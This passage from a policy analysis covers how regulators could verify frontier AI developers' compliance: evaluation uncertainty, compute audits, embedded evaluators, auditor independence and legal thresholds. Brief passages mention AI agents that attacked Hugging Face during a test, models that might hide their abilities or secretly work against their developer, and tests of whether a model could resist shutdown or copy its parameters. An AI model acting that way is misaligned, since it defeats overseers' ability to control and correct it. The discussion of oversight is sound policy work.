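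Repeat testing reduces errors that are independent from one test to the next. If one tester correctly judges whether a model is above the threshold 80% of the time, a majority of three testers with independent errors will be right about 90% of the time. If all three use the same faulty tasks, the figure stays near 80%. Running METR's tasks more often wouldn't narrow its intervals much, because the intervals mostly reflect which tasks METR has. Halving an interval, measured in doublings, takes roughly four times as many tasks. For Mythos Preview, that would reduce the uncertainty from 11 months to about five and a half.

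More tests also take time. METR needs at least one to two weeks for each evaluation, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its system. They recommend that findings state their assumptions and lapse automatically when those no longer hold. A legal finding that a model is below a threshold could likewise lapse when the developer trains the model further or gives it new tools.

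When the evidence is inconclusive, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. Under the imagined law, Anthropic would have had no duties if the government had to prove that Mythos Preview was above 16 hours, but would have had them if Anthropic had to prove that it was below. Putting the burden on the developer also gives it a reason to pay for longer tasks and larger trials, which it would not have if it benefited from doubt. But the developer would also be tempted to test badly, because a weak harness makes a model look safe. The law would therefore have to require evidence that the testers tried hard to bring out the model's abilities.

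Each choice trades off false alarms, which restrict harmless models, against misses, which leave dangerous models unrestricted. Suppose regulators test 100 models over several years, ten of which are dangerous, and each false alarm costs $200 million in delay.

| When regulators act | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models delayed | Total cost if a miss costs $5 billion | Total cost if a miss costs $1 billion |
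|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only on strong evidence | 5 | 2 | $25.4 billion | $5.4 billion |
| When the estimate passes the threshold | 2 | 18 | $13.6 billion | $5.6 billion |
| Even on weak evidence | 1 | 45 | $14 billion | $10 billion |

Waiting for strong evidence is the least expensive policy when misses cost less, but by far the most expensive when each miss costs $5 billion. If a miss could cost $1 trillion, regulators should act even on weak evidence, as long as they respond with delay and extra safeguards rather than a permanent ban. Companies and their customers bear most of the cost of false alarms, while the public bears most of the cost of misses, which is one reason the two groups argue for different margins.

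The proof a court requires depends on the penalty. In American federal courts, *Daubert v Merrell Dow* (1993) tells judges to consider whether a scientific method has been tested, whether experts have reviewed it, and what its error rate is. METR's method is public and its estimates come with uncertainty intervals, so a judge might well admit them. But the defence could cite METR's own statement that none of its figures for GPT-5.6 Sol was robust. A jury would be unlikely to find beyond reasonable doubt that such a model had crossed a threshold, as a criminal charge under the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would require. An agency could more easily defend an order requiring the developer to add safeguards. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v NRDC* (1983), the Supreme Court said that courts should be at their most deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. The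 agency would mainly have to show that it had considered the uncertainty and explained its choice of margin.

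## Whether outsiders can check what companies report

A court or agency can allow for imprecision in a measurement, but only if someone outside the company can take or check it. Most duties proposed for AI developers concern what happens on their own computers, such as following a safety plan, waiting before they use a new model in research, or reserving chips for safety work. Amodei, quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, says evaluators working permanently inside the companies could check such practices "at the level of nuts and bolts", and expects even voluntary standards to work better with these evaluators in place. Sceptics answer that the companies will decide what the evaluators see.

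### What shows from outside

Regulators can gather some evidence without the developer's help. A frontier training run takes tens of thousands of chips, and buying, housing and powering them leaves traces. Erben and colleagues describe how a regulator could map large computing clusters and their owners from company announcements, chip sales, satellite images and electricity use. Relatively few organisations have clusters large enough for a run above the EU's threshold, so the map would cover fairly few owners.

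Cluster reporting would have gaps if it began at too large a size. The revoked US executive order required companies to report any cluster with a peak speed above 10²⁰ FLOP per second, or about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A company did not have to report a cluster of 50,000 H100s, which at 35% utilisation could train a model past the EU's compute threshold in under a week.

A satellite image can show a data centre and its cooling equipment, but not whether the chips inside are training a model or running one for customers. Erben and colleagues think such monitoring is intrusive and so may suit only companies that regulators suspect of persistent fraud.

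Cloud companies know more about the developers that rent chips from them. They already record how many chips each customer uses, for how long and how the chips are connected, so that they can bill for them. A customer that uses tens of thousands of chips on a fast network for several weeks is probably doing a large training run. Regulators could also require cloud companies to identify their biggest customers, much as banks must identify customers to prevent money laundering.

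These records give only an upper limit on the size of a run, since a customer may use the same chips for several jobs. A developer can also split a run between cloud companies, and the records are less independent when the developer and the cloud company belong to the same group, as at Google. About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would need other countries' help to demand the records. Erben and colleagues suggest that a developer could voluntarily ask its cloud company for the records as proof of compliance.

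### Checking a declared training run

When a developer has declared a run, a regulator can compare the two estimates described earlier, one from the hardware and one from the model's design. Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance. The regulator can also check the declaration against electricity use. Suppose a developer declares 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the EU's threshold, and its meters record 21,000 megawatt-hours for the run. If each chip draws 1.5 kilowatts including cooling, the run took 14 million chip-hours. At 35% utilisation, that is about 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twice the declared figure.

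The developer could reply that its chips ran at 18% utilisation, which is low but not absurd. Honest estimates can also differ by a factor of two, so a company that declared half its true compute might not be caught. A company that lied consistently about its chips, model and data would be even harder to catch, because the company supplies every figure except perhaps its electricity use.

A regulator can also use a model's test results to estimate how much compute was used to train it. This needs no confidential information and could reveal undeclared training runs. But a developer with unusually good algorithms would look as if it had hidden compute, and progress in algorithms makes the estimates less reliable every year.

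Researchers have proposed chips that log their own activity for inspectors to read. The technology doesn't exist yet, and using it widely would require chipmakers, cloud companies and many governments to cooperate. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend that the United States speed up work on verification technology so that parties who distrust each other could make agreements about AI.

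### Testing a claim that 25% went to safety research

The limits on AI research described earlier need much finer checks than a compute threshold does. Suppose a company with 50,000 chips states that 25% of its compute last quarter went to published safety work, the share that Lifland and colleagues propose. The chips provide 108 million chip-hours over 90 days, so the company is claiming 27 million for that work. An auditor could check this claim as follows.

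1. **Fix the unit.** If the company runs safety work on old chips that are a third as fast as the rest, 25% of its chip-hours is only 10% of its FLOP. The rule has to state which one counts.

2. **Check the total.** The auditor compares the company's job logs with its list of chips, its cloud invoices and its electricity bills. At 1.5 kilowatts each, 50,000 chips draw 75 megawatts. If the meters show 90, the extra 15 could be power for storage or 10,000 chips that the company left out. With those chips in the total, the safety share would be 21%.

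3. **Draw a sample.** The software that assigns work to chips records who started each job, for which project, on how many chips and for how long. The auditor lists all 27 million chip-hours labelled as safety, picks 60 at random and examines the job that each belongs to. This makes large jobs more likely to come up. If the company has mislabelled 5% of the share, 60 draws have about a 95% chance of catching at least one example. If it has mislabelled 1%, the auditor needs about 300.

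4. **Examine the jobs.** For each job, the auditor reads the code and saved results, asks the researcher what it was for, and reruns a small part if the label looks doubtful.

5. **Find the publication.** Research from one quarter may appear months later, and failed experiments may never appear. The auditor can therefore give only a provisional answer until a deadline for publication has passed.

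6. **Decide what counts as safety work.** As with the limits on AI research, some jobs serve two purposes. One may have trained an ordinary model that safety researchers then studied.

Suppose 42 of the 60 draws are clearly published safety work, six clearly are not, and 12 are arguable. The true share is then about 17.5% if the arguable jobs don't count and 22.5% if they do. The company's figure of 25% looks too high either way. But if the law required 20%, the auditor's view of those 12 draws would decide whether the company had complied. A larger sample would reduce the sampling error, which is about three percentage points here, but would not settle how to classify the arguable jobs. An agency could have two auditors classify the jobs without seeing the company's labels, and publish how often they disagreed.

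### Levels of assurance

Limited access makes an auditor's conclusion less reliable. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels so that readers of an audit know how much confidence it deserves.

| Level | Length | What auditors see | What they can miss | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, which they can question but not open; some internal documents | Undisclosed models and any deliberate concealment | Possible now |
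| 2. Moderate | Months | Records of how the company allocates compute, samples of logs, interviews across departments | Undisclosed training runs, sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| 3. High | Several years | All models, full accounts of compute use, continuous monitoring | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4. Very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, test results on the chips themselves, unannounced inspections | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Possibly late 2027 |

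They estimate very roughly that the lowest level costs $300,000 to $600,000, the next $1 million or more, and the top two several million dollars a year. Even $5 million is 0.5% of the $1 billion in research spending that Ball and Ramakrishnan would use as a trigger, so money is probably not the main obstacle.

An auditor could do most of the 25% check at the moderate level, but not step 2, because ruling out chips the company never mentioned takes full compute accounting, which belongs to the high level. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors at lower levels will probably have to take claims about compute on trust, and in January 2026 they called the high level at least very difficult. A law passed now that required fixed shares of compute would therefore rely partly on the company's word about its total compute.

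Even a careful audit can examine the wrong thing, which Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. An audit of a company's public model, for example, could find it safe and miss an internal version that staff use with fewer safeguards and wider permissions. They recommend auditing the company as a whole. An audit of OpenAI's public products in July 2026 would have missed the agents that attacked Hugging Face, which were running inside a test.

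### Evaluators inside the company

To address these gaps, Amodei proposes embedded evaluators, outsiders with ongoing access similar to an employee's. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR staff have had office space, company computers and access to Anthropic's internal systems since October 2026. They have roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessment teams, except to customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks or incidents, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may publicly question those redactions without revealing what they cover.

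An evaluator with this access could check a 60-day waiting period quite well by reading the logs of who used which model and when. Checking a declared compute figure would be harder, because the design-based estimate needs the number of active parameters, which seems to fall under the architecture that METR may not see.

OpenAI's Sam Altman promised in September to match Anthropic's commitment, and in November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, assessors may see model versions, source code, training data and monitoring systems, among other things, depending on what each evaluation needs. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* sets out the terms.

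| Evaluator | What it examines | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run; a broader study of monitoring is not yet agreed |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's tests of whether models behave as intended | Six weeks; no public results about internal-only models |
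| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

None of the four projects checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which Mowshowitz considers the main job of an embedded evaluator. He welcomes the projects but says they fall well short of what Altman promised, because the evaluators cannot read the company's Slack messages and can talk only to certain staff.

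Apollo is also not allowed to publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer said that staff had switched off a monitor for a week, and no log showed it, OpenAI could keep this out of the report by declining to confirm it. Apollo could then disclose only that OpenAI had declined and how this limited Apollo's conclusions.

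Time is the other constraint. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and contrasts them with the resident teams who examine large banks. Six people could do some of the work. If each draw in the 25% check took half a day, one person could finish all 60 in about six weeks. But the same team might also have to check the safety plan, the waiting period, the incident logs and the security of the model's parameters, every quarter.

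### Staff who report violations

Employees can reveal things that no auditor thought to ask about, including deliberate concealment. For example, an employee may have seen a manager relabel a training run, which a sample of logs is unlikely to show. But employees see only their own part of the company, and a regulator cannot schedule their disclosures, so a lack of reports from staff is weak evidence that a company is complying.

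Many will also stay silent if they could lose their jobs for speaking. The EU's AI Act applies the Union's whistleblower directive, which protects people who report breaches from retaliation. California's SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. It may not cover an engineer who maintains the job scheduler and would be the first to notice missing chips, although the state's general whistleblower law might still help. CalMatters reports that Governor Newsom's expert panel wants to extend the protections to contractors and former employees. Congress may act too, since Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, sees signs of large bipartisan majorities for protecting AI staff.

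A legal right may not be enough to make people candid with outside evaluators. OpenAI recently fired three safety researchers who had worked closely on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately in an outside collaboration. Mowshowitz expects this to discourage others, whether or not the dismissals were justified. Brundage and colleagues suggest paying bounties to people who disclose unaccounted compute, which would offset some of the risk they take.

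### Few auditors and an early deadline

On 29 September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control: monitoring of models, an internal oversight team, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

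The administration's AI task force met the companies on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed at the meeting to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by 31 January.

This gave the companies four weeks, and the accord sets few requirements for the auditor they hire. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it names no common auditor and no single testing method. A company could apparently meet the deadline by signing up for a three-week review at the limited level, in which the auditor accepts most of the company's statements without checking them. OpenAI describes its November agreements as supporting its commitments under the accord, so it may consider this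 part done.

There would have been too few people to meet a stricter deadline. In January, Brundage and colleagues wrote that frontier AI auditing in their full sense did not yet exist. Most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary users, and only a few organisations had more. METR now works with both OpenAI and Anthropic.

Reliable counts of qualified people are hard to find. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* repeats a film's estimate that fewer than 200 people work specifically on AI safety. That looks too low, because Anthropic alone is moving more than 100 additional staff into safety and security work, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). But those staff work for a company that auditors would examine, and many other experts own shares in such a company, so qualified people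 who are also independent must be considerably scarcer.

### Who chooses the auditor

Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the labs, so that the labs will keep working with them. Even an evaluator that covers its own costs faces this pressure, because it needs a lab's permission to come back.

Doubts about evaluators' independence are stronger when the company they assess pays them. Anthropic funds the evaluation work of Accenture, a consulting company with which it has run a joint business group since December 2025. Tom's Guide reports that a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess.

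In finance, a common guideline is that a client providing more than 10% or 15% of an audit firm's fees threatens the firm's independence. An AI auditor that worked only for frontier developers would struggle to stay within that limit. If each developer paid the same, the auditor would need at least seven clients to stay under 15% and ten to keep each at 10%, and there may be only five to ten such developers in the United States. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the limit may have to be higher, or that auditors take other work as well. At the high level of assurance, they would require the audit's funding to come from someone other than the company being audited.

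Licensing gives the state some control over who does the checking. California's AB 1405 of 2025, as introduced, required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and let the public report misconduct. SB 813, from the same year, allowed the attorney general to designate private bodies to certify developers, who could then cite their certification as a defence in some injury lawsuits. People can use a register to identify auditors but not to judge their competence. A legal defence gives developers a reason to seek certification, but also to look for the most lenient certifier, so the scheme depends on the state removing lenient ones.

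California now has laws creating an auditor registry and setting standards for auditors, and CalMatters reports that Newsom has accelerated them. Newsom's expert panel wants the state to license verifiers and revoke the licences of any that lose their independence or expertise. It also recommends considering whether officials should assign evaluations instead of letting companies hire the auditor. At the federal level, Amodei proposes mandatory tests by government agencies or licensed third parties.

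*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) offers evidence from another industry that assigning auditors can help. It describes an experiment with polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there usually chose and paid their own auditors, who reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for airborne particles when the true figure was 59%. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central pool and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to wrongly report that a factory met the limit, and the factories they audited cut pollution.

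The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much assignment alone achieved. It is also easier to repeat a pollution reading than a judgement about whether research counts as safety work. And assignment works only if there are enough independent auditors. If a state had three qualified auditors and two already worked with the company, officials would have only one left to assign.

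An auditor's independence also achieves little if the findings have no consequences. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz supports audits but doubts that they will have "teeth", and wants Anthropic to explain how a law could ensure that they do. As a modest consequence, Brundage and colleagues propose that when a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should assume the worst about whatever it could not see, as financial auditors may do.

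### Trade secrets and security

Companies have real reasons to limit access. The training methods an auditor needs to see may give a company its lead. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks, although Anthropic later became more open. Each additional person with access to a model's parameters is also another target for spies.

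Other industries let outsiders see secrets under strict conditions. Before a merger, a "clean team" reads confidential documents but takes no part in decisions that could exploit them. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI auditors work on company premises and on monitored devices, with different people examining different parts of the company. Software can also let evaluators test a model without seeing its parameters or showing the company the test. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this, but only on small systems not in commercial use.

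The objection is stronger for some duties than for others. Testing whether a model hides its abilities may require access to its parameters. An auditor doing the 25% check mostly needs job logs, invoices and electricity bills, plus the code behind 60 samples. The company could withhold its parameters and full training recipe from that auditor without weakening the check very much.

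## How widely the rules reach and who may change them

Auditors can check only the companies that a law covers, and the right list of companies changes as AI does. If a legislature writes a figure such as 10²⁶ FLOP into a statute, it is clear whom the law covers, but the figure may be wrong within a year or two. If the legislature lets a regulator decide whom to cover, the rule can keep up, but companies will struggle to predict the regulator's decisions and courts will struggle to restrain it. Most proposals now mix the two approaches. Debate over the right mixture began in earnest in 2024 with a California bill that never became law.

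### SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 at first covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, the most common complaint was that as computation got cheaper, the bill would cover far more than frontier models. Legislators responded by limiting the bill to models whose training computation also cost more than $100 million.

The cost condition would have raised the compute threshold without another vote. At the prices Heim and Koessler estimated, $100 million bought about 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations in 2024, and would buy about 2.8 × 10²⁶ in 2026 and 5.3 × 10²⁶ in 2028. Each year the bill would have been less likely to cover small companies, but it would also have exempted increasingly capable models, because developers were learning to do more with the same compute.

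Developers of covered models would have had to submit safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid "critical harms", meaning mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. The attorney general could have sued developers who failed to do so. Critics objected to this new liability and to requirements that developers be able to shut their models down and that cloud companies identify their customers (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025, *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*).

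Few start-ups could spend $100 million on a training run, so they worried mostly about other developers' models. A developer that publishes a model's parameters cannot shut down the copies or stop strangers from removing the safeguards. If it might be liable for what others do with the copies, it may stop publishing, and the start-ups and universities that build on its models would lose that source. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, made this argument against the bill in *Fortune*. Late amendments limited the shutdown duty to copies the developer controlled and made fine-tuners responsible for their own models only if they used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations at a cost above $10 million. Fine-tuning a 10²⁶ model usually takes about a thirtieth of that compute. The final bill therefore hardly touched fine-tuners directly, but they still had reason to worry about the developers whose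 models they used.

Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message, which Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* quotes, he asked whether the law should depend on a model's cost and computation or "evaluate the system's actual risks regardless of these factors". Many of the bill's critics thought it covered too much, but Newsom warned that a law about the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous.

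Both complaints are hard to satisfy at once. Transformer pointed out that if a law covered models by their dangerous abilities and ignored size, somebody would have to test every new model, including thousands that plainly posed no risk, and only the largest companies could afford that. It proposed testing the models above a compute threshold and raising the threshold if the tests found nothing dangerous. This would have exempted start-ups, but it would have missed the kind of small, specialised model Newsom described.

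Newsom asked Li and two other academics to lead the study that became the 2025 California report, and SB 53 followed. The new law kept the figure of 10²⁶ operations despite Newsom's objection to it. It replaced the $100 million cost condition with a revenue test for the heavier duties, and it dropped the general duty of care, the shutdown requirement and the rules for cloud companies. It therefore changed what developers had to do much more than it changed which developers had to do it. The shutdown requirement has since returned as one of the recommendations Newsom published in November 2026. As Wiblin describes it, every major developer would need a tested shutdown plan, including tests of whether a model could resist shutdown or copy its parameters elsewhere.

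### How many models and companies

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models fixed thresholds would cover. It projects that the compute used for AI will grow about fourfold a year, assumes that 30% to 40% of it will go to training released models, and divides that training compute among large and small models in the same proportions as from 2017 to 2023.

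| Threshold | Models above it in April 2025 | Forecast for the end of 2028 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | About 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |
| A tenth of the largest run so far | | 14 to 16 new models a year | 6 to 35 a year |

If the counts grow at a steady rate between those dates, there will be about 65 models above 10²⁵ and 11 above 10²⁶ at the end of 2026. The forecast could be too low because its database lists only notable models, or too high for any one law because it includes models that are available only in, say, China. The relative threshold keeps a regulator's workload stable. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that under a fixed threshold, regulators who already lack technical staff would spread their attention over more and more models that are no longer at the frontier.

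The rules cover far fewer companies than models. In June 2026 Representatives Obernolte and Trahan published a discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, that would apply to companies that had trained a frontier model and earned at least $500 million a year. Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI among the companies it would cover. SB 53 uses nearly the same test for its heavier duties, so those probably apply to the same five companies and few others. New York's RAISE Act, modelled on SB 53, should cover much the same group. The EU's training-compute threshold is ten times lower, and it has no revenue test. About 30 models exceeded that threshold in April 2025, but several came from the same developers, so it probably covered far fewer than 30 companies.

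The federal proposals set the limits in different places.

| Proposal | Whom it covers |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, basic duties | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations |
| FRONTIER Act, safety framework and annual audit | The same, with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Systems that cost over $100 million in compute to train and earned their operator at least $500 million the year before |
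| Anthropic's framework | Developers of very large models with annual AI revenue above $500 million or annual AI research spending above $1 billion |

The FRONTIER Act's revenue threshold, as reported in *Congress moves at tech pace*, is a tenth of SB 53's, so a well-funded start-up would take on the heavier duties much sooner. Anthropic's framework, as Baker Botts describes it, joins its criteria with "or", so it would cover a start-up that has no revenue but meets another criterion. Broadband Breakfast reports that the AI Kill Switch Act applies only if the system itself earned the $500 million in the previous year. Read literally, the bill would exempt every new model during its first year on sale, when people know least about it.

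### Four hard cases

The table applies the main kinds of test to four hypothetical developers. The compute threshold is 10²⁶ operations and the revenue threshold is $500 million a year, each applied alone. The capability test is whether the model can give expert help with a biological weapon, and the use test imposes penalties for harmful uses.

| Developer | Compute | Revenue | Capability | Use |
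|---|---|---|---|---|
| University laboratory that trains a biology model with 10²³ FLOP | Not covered | Covered if the university is large | Covered if the model has the skill | Not covered unless someone misuses the model |
| Start-up that adapts an open model, adding 1% to its compute | Not covered | Not covered | Covered if the original has the skill | Covered like any other business |
| Foreign developer that publishes a model trained with 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Not covered | Probably not covered | Covered, but hard to enforce | Covers local users, rarely the developer |
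| Company that keeps its best model, trained with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, to itself | Covered | Covered if its other products earn enough | Covered once someone tests the model | Not covered unless the model does harm |

Many large universities take in more than $500 million a year, so a revenue test on its own would treat a professor's laboratory like OpenAI. Bommasani and colleagues raise the same problem for established companies in other industries that are only trying out AI. A capability test is fairer in principle but may cost more than the research. At 2024 prices, a run of 10²³ FLOP costs about $70,000 in computing, while the cheapest audit that Brundage and colleagues priced costs about $300,000. A law could exempt research models until they are released, but this would also exempt a dangerous model that someone might steal.

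In the start-up's case, if the open model already has the skill, the capability test covers even the thousands of people who adapt the model only to write marketing copy. The law could cover only those who add the skill or remove a safeguard against it, but a regulator would then have to compare each adapted model with its original. Compute tests cover none of these adapters, including the rare one who spends a few thousand dollars making the model dangerous.

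The foreign developer resembles DeepSeek, which Bommasani and colleagues cite as a reason not to rely on company size. A law can cover such a developer on paper, as the EU's Act does by applying to any provider that puts a model on the European market, wherever it is based. But once people have downloaded the model's parameters, an order to suspend it does little, and collecting a fine depends on the developer having assets within the regulator's reach.

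Legal tests that depend on sales miss models that a company keeps internal. The AI Kill Switch Act covers only systems that a company offers to others. The EU's Act mostly applies once a model is on the market, and its preamble excludes purely internal uses unless they are essential to a service for others or affect people's rights. SB 53 covers internal models better because it applies as soon as a company starts training above the threshold. It also requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. A capability test would also cover internal models, but only if the regulator knew they existed.

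### Changing the rule

The European Commission may raise or lower the 10²⁵ threshold by a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. It may also add benchmarks and indicators, in line with the advice of Bommasani and colleagues that regulators should be able to replace a measure as well as update its value. Parliament and the Council of member states then have three months to object, and can extend this to six.

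Under SB 53, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year from January 2027 whether to update the law's definitions, and the legislature decides. A change that the department recommends in January 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028. SB 1047 would have given officials more power by letting a state agency set the compute figure from 2027, though the $100 million condition would have stayed fixed in the statute.

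The federal proposals of late 2026 rely more on agencies. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* describes Senator Maria Cantwell's plan for the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write standards for systems capable of catastrophic harm. The AI Kill Switch Act would give the Department of Homeland Security 90 days to write its rules. Rep. Sara Jacobs promises in her office's announcement that the SAFE AI Act will be "built to adapt as the technology changes", but the bill's text is not yet available. Major federal rules often take a year or more, so 18 months would not be surprising for an agency starting from nothing.

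The next table compares these delays with two trends described earlier, assuming that the length of task the best models can finish doubles every four months and that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year.

| Route | Delay | Growth in task length meanwhile | Fall in compute needed for the same ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency rules within 90 days | 3 months | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |
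| EU delegated act, with the longest period for objections | 6 months | 2.8 times | 1.7 times |
| SB 53 review followed by a new law | 12 months | 8 times | 3 times |
| Agency with 18 months to write standards | 18 months | 23 times | 5 times |

If the best models could finish a 40-hour task at the start of the 18 months, they could finish a task of about 900 hours by the end, which is more than five months of full-time work. Time horizons are imprecise and the trend may not last, but a standard that named particular tests would probably still be out of date on the day it took effect. The delays are also minimums, because someone has to notice the problem and draft a change first.

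Congress moves even more slowly. Obernolte and Trahan split their June draft into 11 bills, and the House Science Committee approved its share in July. By mid-September none had reached the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), and Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow". Any bill that does not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse.

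Amending a federal threshold could be as hard as enacting it. Lau and colleagues put the Democrats' coming majorities at no fewer than 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a veto by President Trump, who according to AP has bristled at anything that could hinder the industry, would take 290 House votes and 67 Senate votes if every member voted. Democrats would therefore need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. An expiry date could push Congress to revisit a provision. The June draft included one, limiting its override of state laws to three years unless Congress renewed it. Expiry dates suit a restriction on states better than a safety duty, which could lapse simply because Congress was busy.

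### Wording that can survive a lawsuit

Companies are likely to challenge strict rules in court. Wiblin expects claims about free speech, the reach of California's law beyond the state, and due process for the shutdown power. Any rule with heavy penalties could also be challenged as too vague, and federal agencies face questions about how much power Congress gave them.

| Challenge | Wording at risk | Wording more likely to survive |
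|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | Prison for building AI that can "match or exceed" human abilities | A number or a named test, or a duty of reasonable care with civil penalties |
| Free speech | "Publish your view of whether your model threatens society" | "Publish the compute you used, the tests you ran and the results" |
| Reach beyond the state | A limit on how a company uses its chips anywhere | Conditions on models that a company develops or offers in the state |
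| Due process | An immediate shutdown order with no end date | An immediate order with written reasons, an expiry date and a prompt hearing |
| Delegation to a federal agency | An agency decides what "advanced AI" means | Congress sets a purpose and a starting figure, and expressly lets the agency change the figure |

In *Village of Hoffman Estates v Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court said it tolerates more vagueness in economic regulation than in criminal law, and that a requirement of knowledge or intent can reduce the problem. SB 53's vaguer phrases carry only civil penalties, so they are safer from a vagueness challenge than similar ones in the bill by Sanders and Casar, which carries prison sentences of up to 20 years. That bill's recklessness requirement helps, but people can hardly be reckless about crossing a legal limit they cannot identify.

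Bommasani and colleagues conclude from past cases that courts are more likely to uphold a disclosure requirement if the information is "purely factual and uncontroversial" and producing it is not "unduly burdensome". California has lost on this ground before. In *NIFLA v Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the state probably could not force pregnancy centres to post notices about services that included abortion. In *X Corp v Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked part of a law that made social media companies report how they define and handle hate speech and disinformation. SB 53's transparency reports look mostly factual. However, a company required to publish its assessment of catastrophic risk could argue that the assessment is an opinion about a controversial subject. The state would answer that it is asking for the results of the company's own tests.

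A state's laws can affect business in other states. In *National Pork Producers Council v Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although most of the farmers were in other states. The ruling supports safety conditions on models that companies sell to Californians. The proposed cap on computing power for AI research is more open to legal challenge, since many of the chips are in other states and the research may never become a product. The cap would be more likely to survive if the law limited it to research that people in California direct.

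The Supreme Court set a helpful precedent for emergency shutdowns in *Hodel v Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), when it let federal inspectors close a dangerous mine at once because the owner could get a prompt hearing afterwards. The FRONTIER Act's temporary orders follow that pattern, and California's proposed power to order an immediate shutdown could do the same.

Courts have deferred less to federal agencies since *Loper Bright v Raimondo* (2024), when the Supreme Court told judges to decide for themselves what an unclear statute means. If Congress used the term "frontier model" without defining it, a company could persuade a court that the agency had read it too broadly. If Congress expressly authorised the agency to set the numerical threshold, a court would mostly check that the agency stayed within its limits and gave reasons.

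### Trusting the regulator

Even if the law limits officials' discretion, whether they should have it remains an open question. The flexibility that lets a conscientious official act early could also let another punish a critic or protect a friend, and outsiders may not be able to tell which has happened.

In an August 2026 blueprint, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), wrote that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". The administration also finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models that month, but had not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). CNA reports that the administration banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February, four months before it made the company suspend its most advanced models. Officials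 may have had good reasons each time, but a company that cannot see the criteria cannot show that officials misapplied them, and it may decide that the safest course is to stop criticising the government.

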